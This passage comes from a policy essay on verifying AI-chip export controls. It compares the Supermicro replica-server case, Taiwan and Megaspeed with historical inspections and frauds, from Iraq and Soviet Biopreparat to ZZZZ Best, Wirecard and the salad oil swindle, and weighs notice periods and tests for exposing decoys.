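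The host evidently knew about the visit in time to prepare. The dummies may have been relabeled because their serial numbers from August did not match the shipments the officer was coming to check. If so, the same dummy carried different serial numbers in August and December. A numbered seal, or close-up photographs of scratches taken in August, could have exposed the switch. But the August visit was a company audit and the December visit was a government check, so the company and the government would have had to share records.

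The pair put stickers on the dummies as well as on the boxes. Stickers on the dummies would matter only if somebody opened a carton, so Sun was apparently ready for that. A relabeled replica is designed to pass a check in which an officer opens the box and reads the number. To detect the dummies, the officer would have had to open the casing or try to run a machine.

It isn't clear whether the officer was fooled. The Justice Department says only that the dummies were staged "in an attempt to pass" the inspection. Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (2026) that the schemes "deceived both federal authorities and our internal compliance team." Liang has an interest in saying so, because his company's audits look less careless if the schemes also fooled the government. Neither statement gives the rating that the officer proposed.

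### What exposed the scheme

In its statement, the Justice Department credits an FBI investigation, along with BIS and its own national security staff. It cites messages on encrypted apps and the camera footage from the warehouse. It does not say what started the investigation, who owned the cameras, or when investigators got the recordings.

Investigators were probably well into the case before the BIS officer arrived in December. Prosecutors filed the indictment on March 17, 2026, about three months after the visit, whereas BIS cases generally take four to five years. The indictment also covers events as far back as the 2024 audit. The visit may even have been part of the investigation. If so, the officer may have known what was in the boxes, and the check would count as neither a success nor a failure of inspection. It is also possible that the officer noticed something odd and the case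 then moved unusually fast.

The record is clearer for the company audits, both of which ended without stopping the orders. A compliance specialist or lawyer quoted by Fortune (2026) said that "the compliance function" apparently did not detect the scheme. That criticism is a little unfair to the staff who put shipments on hold.

### Supermicro's reviews of itself

In 2024, after the accounting firm EY resigned as Supermicro's auditor, a Supermicro board member also reviewed 11 export transactions on paper. She found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get around export controls or knew of any diversion. Gerut points out that, according to court records, the alleged scheme was under way at the time. The review could not have found the scheme if none of the 11 transactions involved Company-1. If some did, she may have been reading documents that the defendants had falsified.

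A second investigation followed the indictment and finished in August 2026. Supermicro (2026) says the investigation covered the transactions in the indictment and some other customers' transactions. It found no evidence that any current member of senior management knew of the alleged scheme. The company dismissed or disciplined employees in sales, technical support and business development, and its board adopted recommendations for a stronger compliance program.

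The company also said that its compliance personnel "have acted in good faith." That is hard to reconcile with the indictment's account of a compliance worker being entertained at the customer's expense during the August audit. The company may not accept that account, or may regard the episode as only poor judgment. Supermicro did not discuss any individual visit in its announcement, so an outsider can't tell what it now thinks went wrong at the warehouses.

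### Taiwan: a site that could not run the servers

In a separate case in August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Supermicro, with illegally exporting high-end AI servers to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). The month before, Taiwanese authorities had detained four Supermicro employees for questioning over sales to a technology company.

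The indictment reportedly concerns 130 servers, of which 74 reached China. A visit had reportedly found that the site where the servers were supposed to go did not have enough racks, power or bandwidth. These are still charges, and the defendants may be able to rebut them.

If the report is right, the visit produced useful evidence by checking whether the building could run the machines. This is easy to check, and replicas do not help the host, because the visitor is examining the building. Suppose these were eight-chip servers drawing about ten kilowatts each. All 130 would need about 1.3 megawatts before cooling, far more than an ordinary office has. An existing server room might not be enough either, since many supply less than ten kilowatts to each rack. An inspector could establish most of this in an hour by reading the electricity contract, looking at the transformer and counting the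 racks.

Low bandwidth is weaker evidence than low power. The servers cannot run without enough power, but a customer that trains models can bring its data in on disks and needs a fast outside connection much less than a company serving chatbots to the public.

A site that isn't ready does not prove diversion, since an honest buyer may have ordered early. The sensible response is to hold the shipment until the site can take it, or to deliver only as many servers as it can run. This delays an honest buyer, but it stops a diverter who isn't willing to build a real data center.

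The failure in Taiwan therefore seems to have come after the visit, when somebody had the information and the servers still shipped. This resembles the BIS cases in which an officer recommended a listing and nobody acted on it. Requiring someone outside the sales team to sign off on the site's capacity before any server ships might have helped, but better inspection equipment would not have.

### Megaspeed: chips seen and chips imported

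Megaspeed is a Singapore-based company that buys Nvidia chips for data centers in Southeast Asia and rents out their computing power. Some of its chips are suspected to have ended up in China, though nobody has proved this. US and Singaporean officials reportedly carried out a check in June 2025, and Nvidia has said that its own visits found the chips in place. But press reports have described a gap between the number of chips imported and the number that visitors saw. A criminal investigation was confirmed in November 2026.

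Nvidia's statement and the reported gap can both be accurate. Suppose a company imports 10,000 chips and visitors find 6,000 at the sites they tour, all genuine and with the right serial numbers. The visitors can truthfully report that the chips they went to see were in place, while 4,000 remain unaccounted for. The missing chips could be in China, in a warehouse, in transit, under repair or at a site the visitors did not tour. Import figures can also be too high if they count the same hardware twice, for instance when a server crosses a border for assembly and then returns.

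Nvidia's visits should get some weight. Its engineers know the hardware better than any official and would be hard to fool with a dummy. But Nvidia also earns money from the sales it is checking, and a finding that a large customer had diverted chips would be expensive for it. Settling the matter would take a complete list of the chips sold, with a location for each, and visits to every location close enough together that the customer could not move chips between them.

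Inspectors who counted every chip would still not know who was using them. Until the November 2026 rule, a foreign data center could generally rent chips to Chinese customers without a US license.

### The three cases side by side

| Case | Question asked | Test used | What was missed or ignored | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | Did Company-1 still have the servers? | Two company audits, one relying at least partly on the host's photos and videos, and a BIS visit | Replicas in the August 2025 audit; the result of the BIS visit is not public | An FBI investigation; its trigger is undisclosed |
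| Taiwan | Could the site run the servers? | A visit that looked at racks, power and bandwidth | The visit's finding that the site lacked capacity | An investigation by Taiwanese prosecutors |
| Megaspeed | Were the chips in place? | An official check in June 2025 and Nvidia's own visits | Possibly the chips that visitors did not see; diversion is unproved | A reported gap between chips imported and chips seen |

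## Choosing the site, giving notice and getting in

An inspector must be where the violation is before she can select a bad item and recognize it as bad. If she has no chance of getting there, the detection probability is zero, however good the test. Nvidia's visitors, for example, could have counted every chip at the Megaspeed sites they toured and learned nothing about chips kept elsewhere. Hosts have steered visitors to harmless sites, used advance notice to clear out the right site, and used access rules to keep visitors out of the relevant room.

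### Iraq's declared sites

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors went to Iraq twice a year to check two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store that Iraq had declared at its Tuwaitha nuclear research center. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, recalls that these areas took up little more than a quarter of the site. The press had speculated for years about the rest, but the agency had no hard information. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly building an industry to enrich uranium for weapons. According to a former inspector's history on ExportControls.info, the enrichment program was expected to produce large amounts of bomb-usable uranium by the mid-1990s.

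Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the vice chairman of Iraq's atomic energy commission, repeatedly told inspectors that Iraq had followed all the safeguards rules for its reactor, according to Physics Today (1992). That is doubtful, because Iraq admitted in July 1991 that it had secretly produced six grams of plutonium. But even if Iraq had followed every rule at the reactor, inspectors there would have learned nothing about the enrichment program. If they could have picked one building at random from all of Tuwaitha on each visit, they would have had roughly a three in four chance each time of entering an undeclared area. They might not have understood what they saw, but they would have had a reason to ask about it.

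In April 1991 Iraq accepted ceasefire terms that let inspectors visit undeclared sites as well as declared ones. The first team arrived in May and soon located most of the declared nuclear material. Iraqi staff helped, and showed the team where they had buried reactor fuel in farmland during the bombing. But at the suspected enrichment buildings, somebody had stripped out the equipment, wrecked some buildings further after the air raids, and scattered debris from elsewhere to cover traces of earlier work.

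Iraq said it had made transformers at another site, Tarmiya. The team noticed that the plant had needed a huge supply of electricity and had rows of identical distribution cabinets, which didn't fit that account. This was the opposite of the mismatch at the Taiwanese server site, which reportedly had too little power for its declared purpose.

Reconnaissance photographs then showed that, immediately after the team left, Iraqis dug up and removed disc-shaped objects buried outside Tuwaitha. These were magnets for calutrons, machines that enrich uranium by separating its atoms in a magnetic field. After American experts who had worked on calutrons in the Second World War studied the team's photographs of Tarmiya, the plant's purpose became much clearer. The announced visit had found no enrichment equipment, but it was still useful because Iraq started moving equipment when it thought the danger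 had passed, and reconnaissance photographed the move.

### Four days at one gate and no warning at the next

In June 1991, the second team went looking for the magnets. Intelligence indicated they were at the Abu Ghraib army barracks. The United Nations' *Field Coverage* records that Iraq turned the inspectors away on June 23 and 25 and let them in on June 26, after the equipment was gone.

The UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Ninety-Fifth Meeting* (1991) contains the diplomats' complaints. The American representative said that the inspectors at one point had to step aside to let heavy moving equipment into the camp. The French representative said that four days had been lost. The British representative acknowledged that the inspection had fallen on a religious holiday, but said the holiday did not seem to have slowed the Iraqi crews.

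Three days later, intelligence again showed where the equipment was, and this time the team arrived without notice at the gates of another large military camp. The guards refused to admit them. During the argument, two inspectors climbed a nearby water tower and saw a convoy leaving through a rear exit. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment. Many loads were only partly covered, and several vehicles had stalled in the rush.

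Iraq had no warning, but it still got the convoy out of the camp while the inspectors were arguing at the front. The surprise only left it without time to hide the loads. The evidence came from the two people who thought to look at the back, so a surprise visit needs somebody at every exit before the inspectors ask to enter.

Iraq then let UN officials inspect objects at Fallujah, but the officials reported that these were not the objects in the convoy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Again Vows U.N. Access to Nuclear Sites*. On July 7, under growing international pressure, Iraq declared three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of previously unreported natural uranium.

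In September the sixth team, again acting on intelligence, entered two buildings in central Baghdad and seized documents on the design of a nuclear weapon. Iraqi officials refused to let the inspectors leave the parking lot with the papers, and the standoff lasted several days, but the inspectors kept them. The right to enter a site is much less useful if inspectors can't take evidence away.

Few inspectors have the advantages these teams had. Iraq had just lost a war, sanctions were in force, and governments with reconnaissance aircraft and satellites gave the teams information. The goods were also enormous. AI servers are much easier to miss. At roughly 50 to a truck, the 2,107 units in the Supermicro case would fit on about 40 ordinary-looking freight trucks. An agency looking for undeclared stores of servers would have to start from sales records, customs data, electricity use and informants.

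### The Soviet laboratories of January 1991

The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, but the convention has no provision for inspections. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run a laboratory in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a huge secret weapons program under a supposedly civilian agency, Biopreparat. The United States and Britain protested in spring 1990. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published Kremlin papers showing that ministers knew of the concealment and decided to continue it. In October 1990 the three countries agreed to visit one another's suspect sites.

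Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy chief, hosted the visitors and later defected. According to *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), the Soviet foreign ministry left the choice of sites to the hosts, and the defense ministry refused to open any of its own. Biopreparat had about forty facilities in fifteen cities and offered four. One was a small institute near Moscow with no suspicious germs. Another was Pasechnik's old laboratory, because the visitors were sure to ask for it and the staff had already removed the evidence. The other two, Obolensk and Vector, had something to hide. In Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis*, Davis, a British intelligence officer on the visit, remembers the four as places that worried the West. Both accounts can be right, since the hosts knew what their visitors suspected.

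The hosts then used up the visitors' time. They had told the bus driver not to hurry, and at the first institute the director's talk and a long lunch took most of a day. Staff had stocked vodka and cognac. Alibek had ordered a complete disinfection of Obolensk and Vector the weekend before. At Obolensk, the director warned the visitors that entering some laboratories might mean two weeks in quarantine, and they hesitated. The quarantine rule was real, but after the disinfection they could have walked through without protective clothing.

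Davis had brought a map, and at Obolensk he pointed to a building that contained a chamber for testing explosive devices. A guide claimed to have lost the key to one room, then said the light bulb was out. When Davis produced a flashlight, the guide grabbed it. The flashlight eventually revealed dents of the kind that explosive fragments make. The guide blamed workmen who had hammered an ill-fitting door into place. Alibek writes that the guide should have given the more plausible answer the hosts had ready, that the tests were for defense against germ weapons.

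At Vector, a laboratory complex in Siberia, the visitors saw fermenters larger than a Western vaccine maker would use. When Davis's group asked about smallpox, the tour stopped for about an hour while the hosts made telephone calls. Alibek avoided a request for samples by offering to seek permission, which would take time. In Leningrad the visitors noticed a powerful milling machine that had been too heavy to move, and a deputy director said it was for salt.

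Alibek's book is a defector's memoir, written years later, but Davis independently describes the struggle over the flashlight and the story about the hammer. The visitors' suspicions came mostly from fixed equipment and from staff who had to improvise. The germs were gone, and in Davis's words everything was "squeaky clean."

Biopreparat reported the visits to its superiors as a kind of victory, because the delegation had grown suspicious but could prove nothing. Hoffman agrees that the visitors left more suspicious. A change of government led to official confirmation. In April 1992, President Boris Yeltsin issued a decree that, according to The Spectator (1993), confirmed the program had been offensive. Britain, the United States and Russia signed a further agreement that September. By April 1994 their experts had visited five sites in Russia under it, all non-military, according to a ministerial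 answer in Hansard (1994). Russia's military laboratories, which the hosts had refused to show in 1990, were still closed to them.

### Notice of the visit and notice of the site

Alibek's staff had three months to prepare and knew which buildings the visitors would probably see. The missile treaties of the same period gave the host notice of a visit before telling it which site would be inspected. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. For a short-notice inspection, the visiting side announced its arrival at least 16 hours ahead but had to name the site only between 4 and 24 hours after landing. The host then had one hour to stop missiles and launchers from leaving that site, and nine hours to bring the inspectors there.

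The host therefore had up to a day or two to arrange interpreters, buses and escorts, but only an hour to move a missile out once it knew the site. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991, which covered long-range weapons, kept the 16-hour notice of arrival. New START, which followed in 2010 and expired in February 2026, lengthened it to 32 hours.

This sequence also makes staging harder. Suppose a company has enough real servers to fill one of its five warehouses. With a week's notice of which warehouse will be inspected, it can move the servers there. If it finds out only an hour before the doors close, it has to guess in advance, and it will be wrong four times in five.

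The IAEA gives even shorter notice at centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Operators closely guard the design of the machines, which stand in long rows called cascades. Under an arrangement from the early 1980s, inspectors can ask at unpredictable times to enter the cascade hall, and the operator must admit them within two hours. That is enough time to cover a sensitive part, but not to rearrange the pipes between centrifuges to make weapons-grade uranium and then put them back. The agency's 1997 model protocol, which followed the discoveries in Iraq, sets 24 hours' notice for most visits to other places. If the inspectors are already at a site for another purpose, the notice can be as short as two hours.

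### Checks that the host government schedules

BIS has no such rights in China. Under a 2004 understanding between the two governments on end-use visits, China's Ministry of Commerce schedules the checks and its officials attend them. The arrangement gives BIS access to Chinese companies, which would be unlikely to admit a foreign official without their government's approval. But the ministry learns the company's name before the visit, and an official who attends can influence what staff are willing to say.

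BIS gives a government 60 days to arrange a visit before starting to list the company. That is a reasonable time for a busy ministry, but it is also long enough for nearly any deception, including ordering a new set of replicas.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General blamed weak monitoring inside BIS for the 23 verifications in China and Hong Kong that never took place, so delay by the ministry does not explain every missing check. Publishing the date of each request, the date of the visit and the reason for any failure would show how much of the delay the host causes.

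### What drug inspectors have measured

Surprise should help, but measuring how much requires comparing similar sites inspected with and without warning. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been trying to make such a comparison. It almost always inspects US factories without notice but has generally given factories abroad up to 12 weeks' warning, according to GAO's *FDA Should Take Additional Steps to Improve Its Foreign Inspection Program* (2022). Several investigators told GAO that the warning made it harder to see how a plant normally runs.

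From January 2014 to August 2015, the FDA cut the notice for inspections in India to one business day or less. It then let the initiative lapse, partly because it had no adequate protocol or criteria for judging the results. It kept some practices it had found useful, such as having colleagues brief investigators before an inspection and arranging travel, including visas and hotel bookings, without involving the factories. A request for a visa invitation can reveal an inspection date even if the agency leaves it out of every official letter.

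The FDA began a better-designed pilot in India and China in March 2022. According to GAO's *FDA Should Implement Strategies to Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024), factories in one group get 72 hours' notice or less, sometimes under an hour, and those in the other get at least eight weeks. The FDA is comparing the violations found, the time and money spent, and the investigators' own reports, and wants about 250 inspections in each group.

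| Country | Pilot inspections started by May 2024 | Without notice or at short notice | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 114 | 94 | 20 |
| China | 28 | 16 | 12 |
| Both | 142 | 110 | 32 |

By October 2025 the pilot was about 61 percent complete and its evaluation was still in progress, according to Sweeney (2025), in *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates*. The FDA had announced in May 2025, before the evaluation was finished, that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad. The agency did not say how many inspections it planned or whether it would go beyond India and China, according to *FDA to expand unannounced foreign inspections*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

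The pilot's results may be hard to interpret when they arrive. For safety, the FDA sends two investigators on the pilot's unannounced visits, whereas most of its inspections have historically had one. If the pilot's announced visits still have one, a higher violation rate in the other group could come from surprise or from the second investigator. The short-notice group also mixes factories that had three days to tidy up with factories that had minutes, which could hide a strong effect of true surprise.

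The pilot also includes too few inspections to reliably detect smaller improvements. In fiscal 2019, 13 percent of FDA drug inspections found problems serious enough to warrant regulatory action. With that starting rate and 250 inspections in each group, the pilot would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to about 22 or 23 percent. It could easily miss a rise to 17 percent, even though that would mean the agency was catching nearly a third more bad factories.

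Announced inspections still catch some violations. FDA inspectors have found more than twice as many serious deficiencies at overseas sites as at American ones, even with advance notice, according to Xtalks' *Unannounced FDA Inspections Expand Abroad*. Some violations are built into a plant, and some managers don't recognize them as violations. Someone diverting AI chips knows what they are hiding, so advance notice probably helps them more than it helps a careless drug maker.

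### Warnings underground

The Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, where an explosion killed 29 miners on April 5, 2010, shows how little warning some hosts need. US law forbids advance notice of mine inspections, but federal investigators found that staff of the mine's owner, Massey Energy, routinely gave it. Guards at the gate radioed that inspectors had arrived, and the mine office passed the word underground.

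The inspectors still had to sign in and travel to the working areas. In that time crews could improve the airflow, spread the crushed rock that keeps coal dust from exploding, or stop work, so the inspectors saw safer conditions than the miners usually worked in. A jury convicted the mine's security chief in 2011 of lying to investigators about the warnings and trying to have records destroyed. A former superintendent later pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that included warning miners of inspections.

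These convictions prove that the practice existed, but not how many violations it concealed. Afterward, federal inspectors at some troubled mines took control of the telephones on arrival. That targets the period that matters, between the gate guard seeing the inspectors and the inspectors reaching the work. A data center operator could stop a forbidden job in that time, even if it were only long enough to print a visitor's badge.

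### Managed access, step by step

Some of a host's reasons for keeping inspectors out are genuine. A chemical company has recipes its competitors would like to see, and a data center holds its customers' private information. Managed access is a way to answer inspectors' questions while protecting such secrets. The IAEA's 1997 protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect the same year, both provide for it.

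1. The inspector states what she needs to establish and which area she has to see.
2. The host identifies what is sensitive in that area and proposes limits that protect it.
3. They agree on the limits. The Chemical Weapons Convention's examples include removing papers from offices, covering equipment, logging off computers and letting only one inspector enter a room.
4. The inspector looks, measures or takes samples within those limits. The parties can restrict the analysis of a sample to whether a listed chemical is present, so that the laboratory does not learn the rest of the recipe.
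5. If the limits leave her question open, the host must make every reasonable effort to answer it in another way, for example by uncovering part of a machine.
6. She records what she saw and what the host kept from her, so that a reader of the report knows how far the finding extends.

The fifth step distinguishes managed access from obstruction. At Obolensk the hosts made visitors choose between quarantine and staying outside, and offered no other way to learn what was in the laboratories. Under managed access, the visitors could have asked to watch through a window or to have staff collect samples in front of them. A visitor willing to accept two weeks of quarantine might also have exposed the bluff, though at some risk if the warning had been true.

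A host may let inspectors enter only some of its rooms. The convention's list includes random selective access, in which the inspectors choose a number of buildings or rooms themselves. Suppose a site has 40 rooms and four contain undeclared machines. Inspectors who enter ten rooms at random have about a 70 percent chance of entering at least one of the four, compared with zero if the host picks the ten. The disruption is much the same either way, so insisting on choosing the rooms is some evidence that the host is hiding something.

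Covers need similar care. A data-center operator can reasonably hide customers' names and switch off screens, but a cover that also hides the serial number and cooling fans could conceal a replica.

### The challenge inspection that nobody has requested

Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention go to declared sites. A member state that suspects a violation elsewhere can request a challenge inspection of any location in another member state, and the accused state cannot refuse. The convention's executive council can block a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only by a three-quarters majority and within 12 hours.

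| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the team lands | The accused state learns the location |
| Within 12 hours after landing | It starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| Within 36 hours after landing | It brings the team to the site's perimeter |
| Within 108 hours after landing | It gives the team access inside the perimeter |
| After access begins | The inspection lasts up to 84 hours, unless both sides extend it |

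The accused state can therefore lawfully take about five days to open the doors after learning the location. Iraq's delay at Abu Ghraib, which outraged the Security Council, would have been within that limit. In the meantime, the vehicle records and the team's right to watch the exits once it reaches the perimeter would probably expose a convoy carrying magnets. They would be less effective against a host who shreds documents, washes out a reactor vessel, or carries away a few small items in the first hours, although cleaning can leave traces that a laboratory will find.

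No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. Member states may never have had strong enough suspicions, or the possibility of an inspection may have deterred cheating. The accuser also takes risks. It may have to reveal how it knows about a site, it invites a retaliatory request, and if the team finds nothing, the accused can advertise the result. Giving the accused five days to clean up makes it more likely that the team will find nothing. Inspections that require a government to make a public accusation are a weak basis for routine checks, and any arrangement for data centers would work better if some visits to undeclared sites happened automatically.

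### How much notice each deception needs

According to Sweeney, the FDA announces inspections mainly so that the right records and staff are available. For foreign inspections, its reasons also include visas, travel, translators, safety and cost. These are all reasonable, but most are reasons to notify the country rather than the site.

In the first phase of the pilot in India, investigators could not complete two inspections as planned, because one factory had gone out of business and another, already under an import ban, told them it was not ready. Both times they went to a different factory the next day. In two other cases a foreign regulator was already on the premises, which caused no trouble. An agency with a second site ready therefore loses little from an occasional wasted trip. An absent manager is a smaller problem, because inspectors can count goods at once and return for the records.

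Safety and cost are stronger objections to surprise visits. If a surprise visit takes two investigators instead of one, the same staff can make only half as many visits, so each must catch more than twice as many violations as an announced one to be worth the change. Surprise adds nothing when a violation takes months to remove, and the agency would do better to announce the visit and send one person. But if the host can remove the violation in an hour, an announced visit catches almost nobody, so surprise is easily worth the second investigator.

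The right notice period therefore depends on how long the host needs to hide evidence. In the table, the disinfection figure comes from Alibek's account and the rest are estimates.

| What the host has to do | Time needed | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a forbidden computing job and clear the screens | Minutes | Records that the host cannot alter; surprise alone is too slow |
| Drive away a truck that is already loaded | Minutes | Watching the exits before announcing the visit |
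| Relabel a few dozen replicas already in storage | Hours | Arrival within an hour of naming the site |
| Relabel 2,107 replicas with 100 workers | About 14 hours | Notice of a few hours |
| Load 2,000 servers onto trucks and leave | Most of a day | Notice of a few hours, with the exits watched |
| Disinfect a laboratory | A weekend | Notice of a day |
| Borrow genuine servers from another site and install them | Several days | Notice of a day, or visits to both sites at once |
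| Rent an office, furnish it and rehearse the staff | One to several weeks | Notice of a few days |
| Have replicas made | Weeks | Notice of a few days, if none are in storage |
| Bring several megawatts of power to a building | Many months | Even several weeks' notice |

By this reckoning, the three months before the Soviet visits were enough time for a host to do everything except remove the heaviest equipment. The FDA's pilot gives at most 72 hours' notice, which would be too short to rent an office or commission replicas but would leave plenty of time to clean, relabel or truck goods away.

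The times apply only if the host starts preparing when the notice arrives, but a host who expects a visit some day can prepare now. Some deceptions are expensive to keep ready, because genuine servers borrowed from another site earn nothing there and a staff of actors needs wages. Replicas cost almost nothing to keep. If they stay in the warehouse all year with the right labels on, they are as ready for a surprise visit as for an announced one, and the inspector has to test the machines to find them.

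## Testing whether the site and the goods are real

An inspector who reads the label on a carton is only recognizing the goods by comparing what she sees with what she expected to see. A host can easily copy anything she merely looks at. A test measures a property that the decoy lacks and that the host would struggle to supply. For example, a jeweler can test a gold bar's density by weighing it in air and then in water, instead of relying on its stamp. A gold-coated tungsten bar would pass that test because tungsten is almost as dense as gold, so the jeweler would need a different test to catch it.

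No single test rules out every decoy, but a test only has to make passing cost the host more than the deception is worth. An eight-chip AI server costs about $350,000, so a diverter can afford to spend a lot on a fake, though the replicas in the Supermicro case seem to have been simple. For a building or a bank account, the closest thing to a measurement is evidence from someone the host does not control.

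### ZZZZ Best and the building in Sacramento

ZZZZ Best was a California carpet-cleaning company that Barry Minkow started as a teenager and took public in 1986. By then it claimed to earn most of its money restoring buildings after fires and floods. The restoration contracts were fictitious and made up 90 percent of its reported profits, according to Auditing Cases' *ZZZZ Best Company, Inc*, which draws on a 1988 congressional hearing.

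The company's auditors, Ernst & Whinney, insisted on seeing some of the work. Minkow tried to put them off, then sent two men to Sacramento to find a large building with construction going on. The men posed as leasing agents and got the keys for a weekend by saying a big tenant wanted a tour. They hung placards naming ZZZZ Best as the contractor and paid the building's security guard to greet the visitors as if he were expecting them.

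Larry Gray, the partner in charge of the audit, toured three floors on Sunday, November 23, 1986. He wrote in his files that the visit had helped him understand the damage and the kind of work the company could do. The building had never been damaged, and the workers were just finishing it. A month earlier, Gray had looked around Sacramento by himself and picked out the same building as the likely site. That probably reassured him, but Minkow's men had chosen it the same way, by looking for a big building with builders in it.

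Gray told Congress that he had not checked the building permit or asked the owner about an insurance claim, because he thought the client's paperwork made this unnecessary. He had also signed a letter agreeing to come without colleagues and not to telephone the contractors, the insurers or the building's owner. Calling any of them, or checking the city's permit records, would probably have ended the fraud. So might asking the law firm on the 17th floor whether its offices had flooded, since a burst of water from the roof had supposedly done some of the worst damage there.

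An earlier auditor, George Greenspan, had not visited any sites. He told Congress that at least six sources, including payment for the work, had satisfied him that the jobs existed. But he had confirmed the contracts with Tom Padgett, who was part of the scheme and ran the company that supposedly handed out the work. The payments also proved little, because Minkow paid ZZZZ Best with checks from the accounts of invented customers, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. Checking more sources adds little assurance if they all depend on the host.

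Ernst & Whinney resigned in June 1987, after its staff found canceled checks from Minkow to an informant who had accused Minkow's company of fraud and then retracted the accusation. The firm's officials told the hearing that they were victims of a "well-orchestrated fraud," the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported. The staging was elaborate, and Minkow spent millions of dollars on such tours, but the firm chose to sign the letter. If a data-center operator allows a tour only if the visitor agrees not to call the landlord or the power company, the visitor should report the site as unverified.

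### Wirecard and the bank confirmations

Auditors can't count the money in a bank account, so they ask whoever holds it to confirm the balance in writing. The German payments company Wirecard said it had €1.9 billion in Asian escrow accounts, where a trustee holds money on behalf of others. According to ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, Wirecard announced on June 22, 2020, that the money was missing.

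EY, Wirecard's auditor and the successor of Ernst & Whinney, had received the right answer from the trustee four years earlier. In early 2016 it asked the trustee in Singapore, Citadelle Corporate Services, to confirm that it held about €150 million for Wirecard. A Citadelle director replied in writing that he had held no money for Wirecard at the end of 2015, according to The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023). When EY asked Wirecard to clarify, Wirecard's head of accounting answered that the letter covered only "direct cash" and not "trustee cash," and that another department would surely send a second confirmation. Citadelle confirmed the €150 million the same day.

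EY had exposed the contradiction by writing to someone outside Wirecard, but it then took the contradiction back to Wirecard, which had every reason to explain it away. EY has said that Singapore's secrecy laws obliged it to rely on the trustee instead of asking the bank where the accounts supposedly were. Such laws do stop banks from discussing accounts with strangers, but account holders can usually consent to disclosure, and a refusal would have been a warning. A special investigator for the German parliament later found that in the 2018 audit, too, confirmations from the trustee and Wirecard's partners were the only support for the revenue from this business, as reported in The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in 'dynamite' report*.

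Another accounting firm, KPMG, was harder to satisfy. Wirecard's supervisory board hired it in October 2019 after press allegations of invented sales. Before the end of that year, the first trustee quit and the money supposedly moved to two other banks under a new one. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) describes a visit to the banks on March 4, 2020, when a branch employee said that the balances belonged to Wirecard. KPMG also received scans of confirmation letters from both banks and compared them with the account statements. One bank had confirmed €1,000 less than expected for each of its two accounts, and KPMG received a plausible explanation for the difference.

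KPMG still would not call the confirmations reliable. It wanted them directly from the department at each bank that handles such inquiries, and it had not received them when it reported in April. In June the two banks told EY that they could not match the account numbers to any accounts, Philstar (2020) reported. One said that Wirecard was "not even a depositor," according to Fortune (2020).

Philippine investigators say that an employee at a Manila bank branch admitted taking 10 million pesos to issue bogus certificates, according to the Inquirer's *Ex-DOTr exec, others face raps in Wirecard scam*. A specialist in bank confirmations told Fortune (2020) that such an "inside man" is rarely the person with authority to confirm a balance, so the fraud depends on steering auditors toward him. finews.asia's *Wirecard Dupe With Hollywood Methods* relays a German magazine's report that Wirecard's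 chief operating officer probably hired actors and set up sham bank offices. That account is secondhand and hedged, and a bribed employee in a genuine branch could have deceived the auditors without sham offices.

An inspector should therefore get the address of the bank's responsible department from the bank's head office or the central bank, and write to that department directly. EY could also have asked Wirecard to transfer €200 million by the end of the day to an account EY chose, which Wirecard could not have done with forged documents. The amount would have had to be large, because Wirecard might have borrowed enough to make a small transfer.

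Some details of the 2016 exchange come from the chief witness, a former executive who is on trial himself, though emails support the main points. Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) gives January 14 as the date for the verdict on Wirecard's former chief executive and two co-defendants.

### Water under the salad oil

Anthony De Angelis stored vegetable oil in 139 leased tanks in Bayonne, New Jersey, and borrowed against it. Lenders trusted the warehouse receipts because an American Express subsidiary inspected the tanks and vouched for their contents. According to Time's *The Man Who Fooled Everybody*, one of De Angelis's men would climb a tank, drop in a weighted tape and shout down to the inspector that the tank was 90 percent full.

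In the salad oil swindle, many of the tanks were empty, so the inspector wrote down a number the host had made up. Others were full of water with a thin layer of oil on top. An honest inspector with her own tape would have got the same reading in those tanks, because a tape measures only the depth of a liquid. According to Novel Investor's *Lessons from the Salad Oil Swindle*, a blogger's notes on a book about the case, most of the tanks held salt water. Pipes also linked the tanks, so the staff could pump the same oil from one to another ahead of the inspectors.

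Cheap measurements would have exposed the water in De Angelis's tanks. An inspector could have used a bottle that opens at a chosen depth to take a sample from near the bottom. De Angelis might have defeated that test by fitting a pipe full of real oil under the hatch, but a pressure reading at the base of the tank would have been harder to fake. Water is about 9 percent denser than soybean oil, and salt water is denser still, so a tank 15 meters deep and filled mostly with water would have shown too much pressure for its depth.

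At one point De Angelis had loans on three times as much oil as the tanks could hold, so the lenders could have seen that something was wrong by comparing their receipts, without anyone climbing a tank. But they competed with each other and never did. His company went bankrupt in November 1963 after losing heavily on oil futures, and the receivers who came in to look for its assets found the fraud, according to MoneyWeek's *Great frauds in history*.

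### X-rays at Votkinsk

Arms-control negotiators had to assume the other side might try something like this with missiles. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the longer-range SS-25, which the Soviet Union assembled at Votkinsk, in the Urals. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars, so an inspector looking at a canister could not tell which missile was inside.

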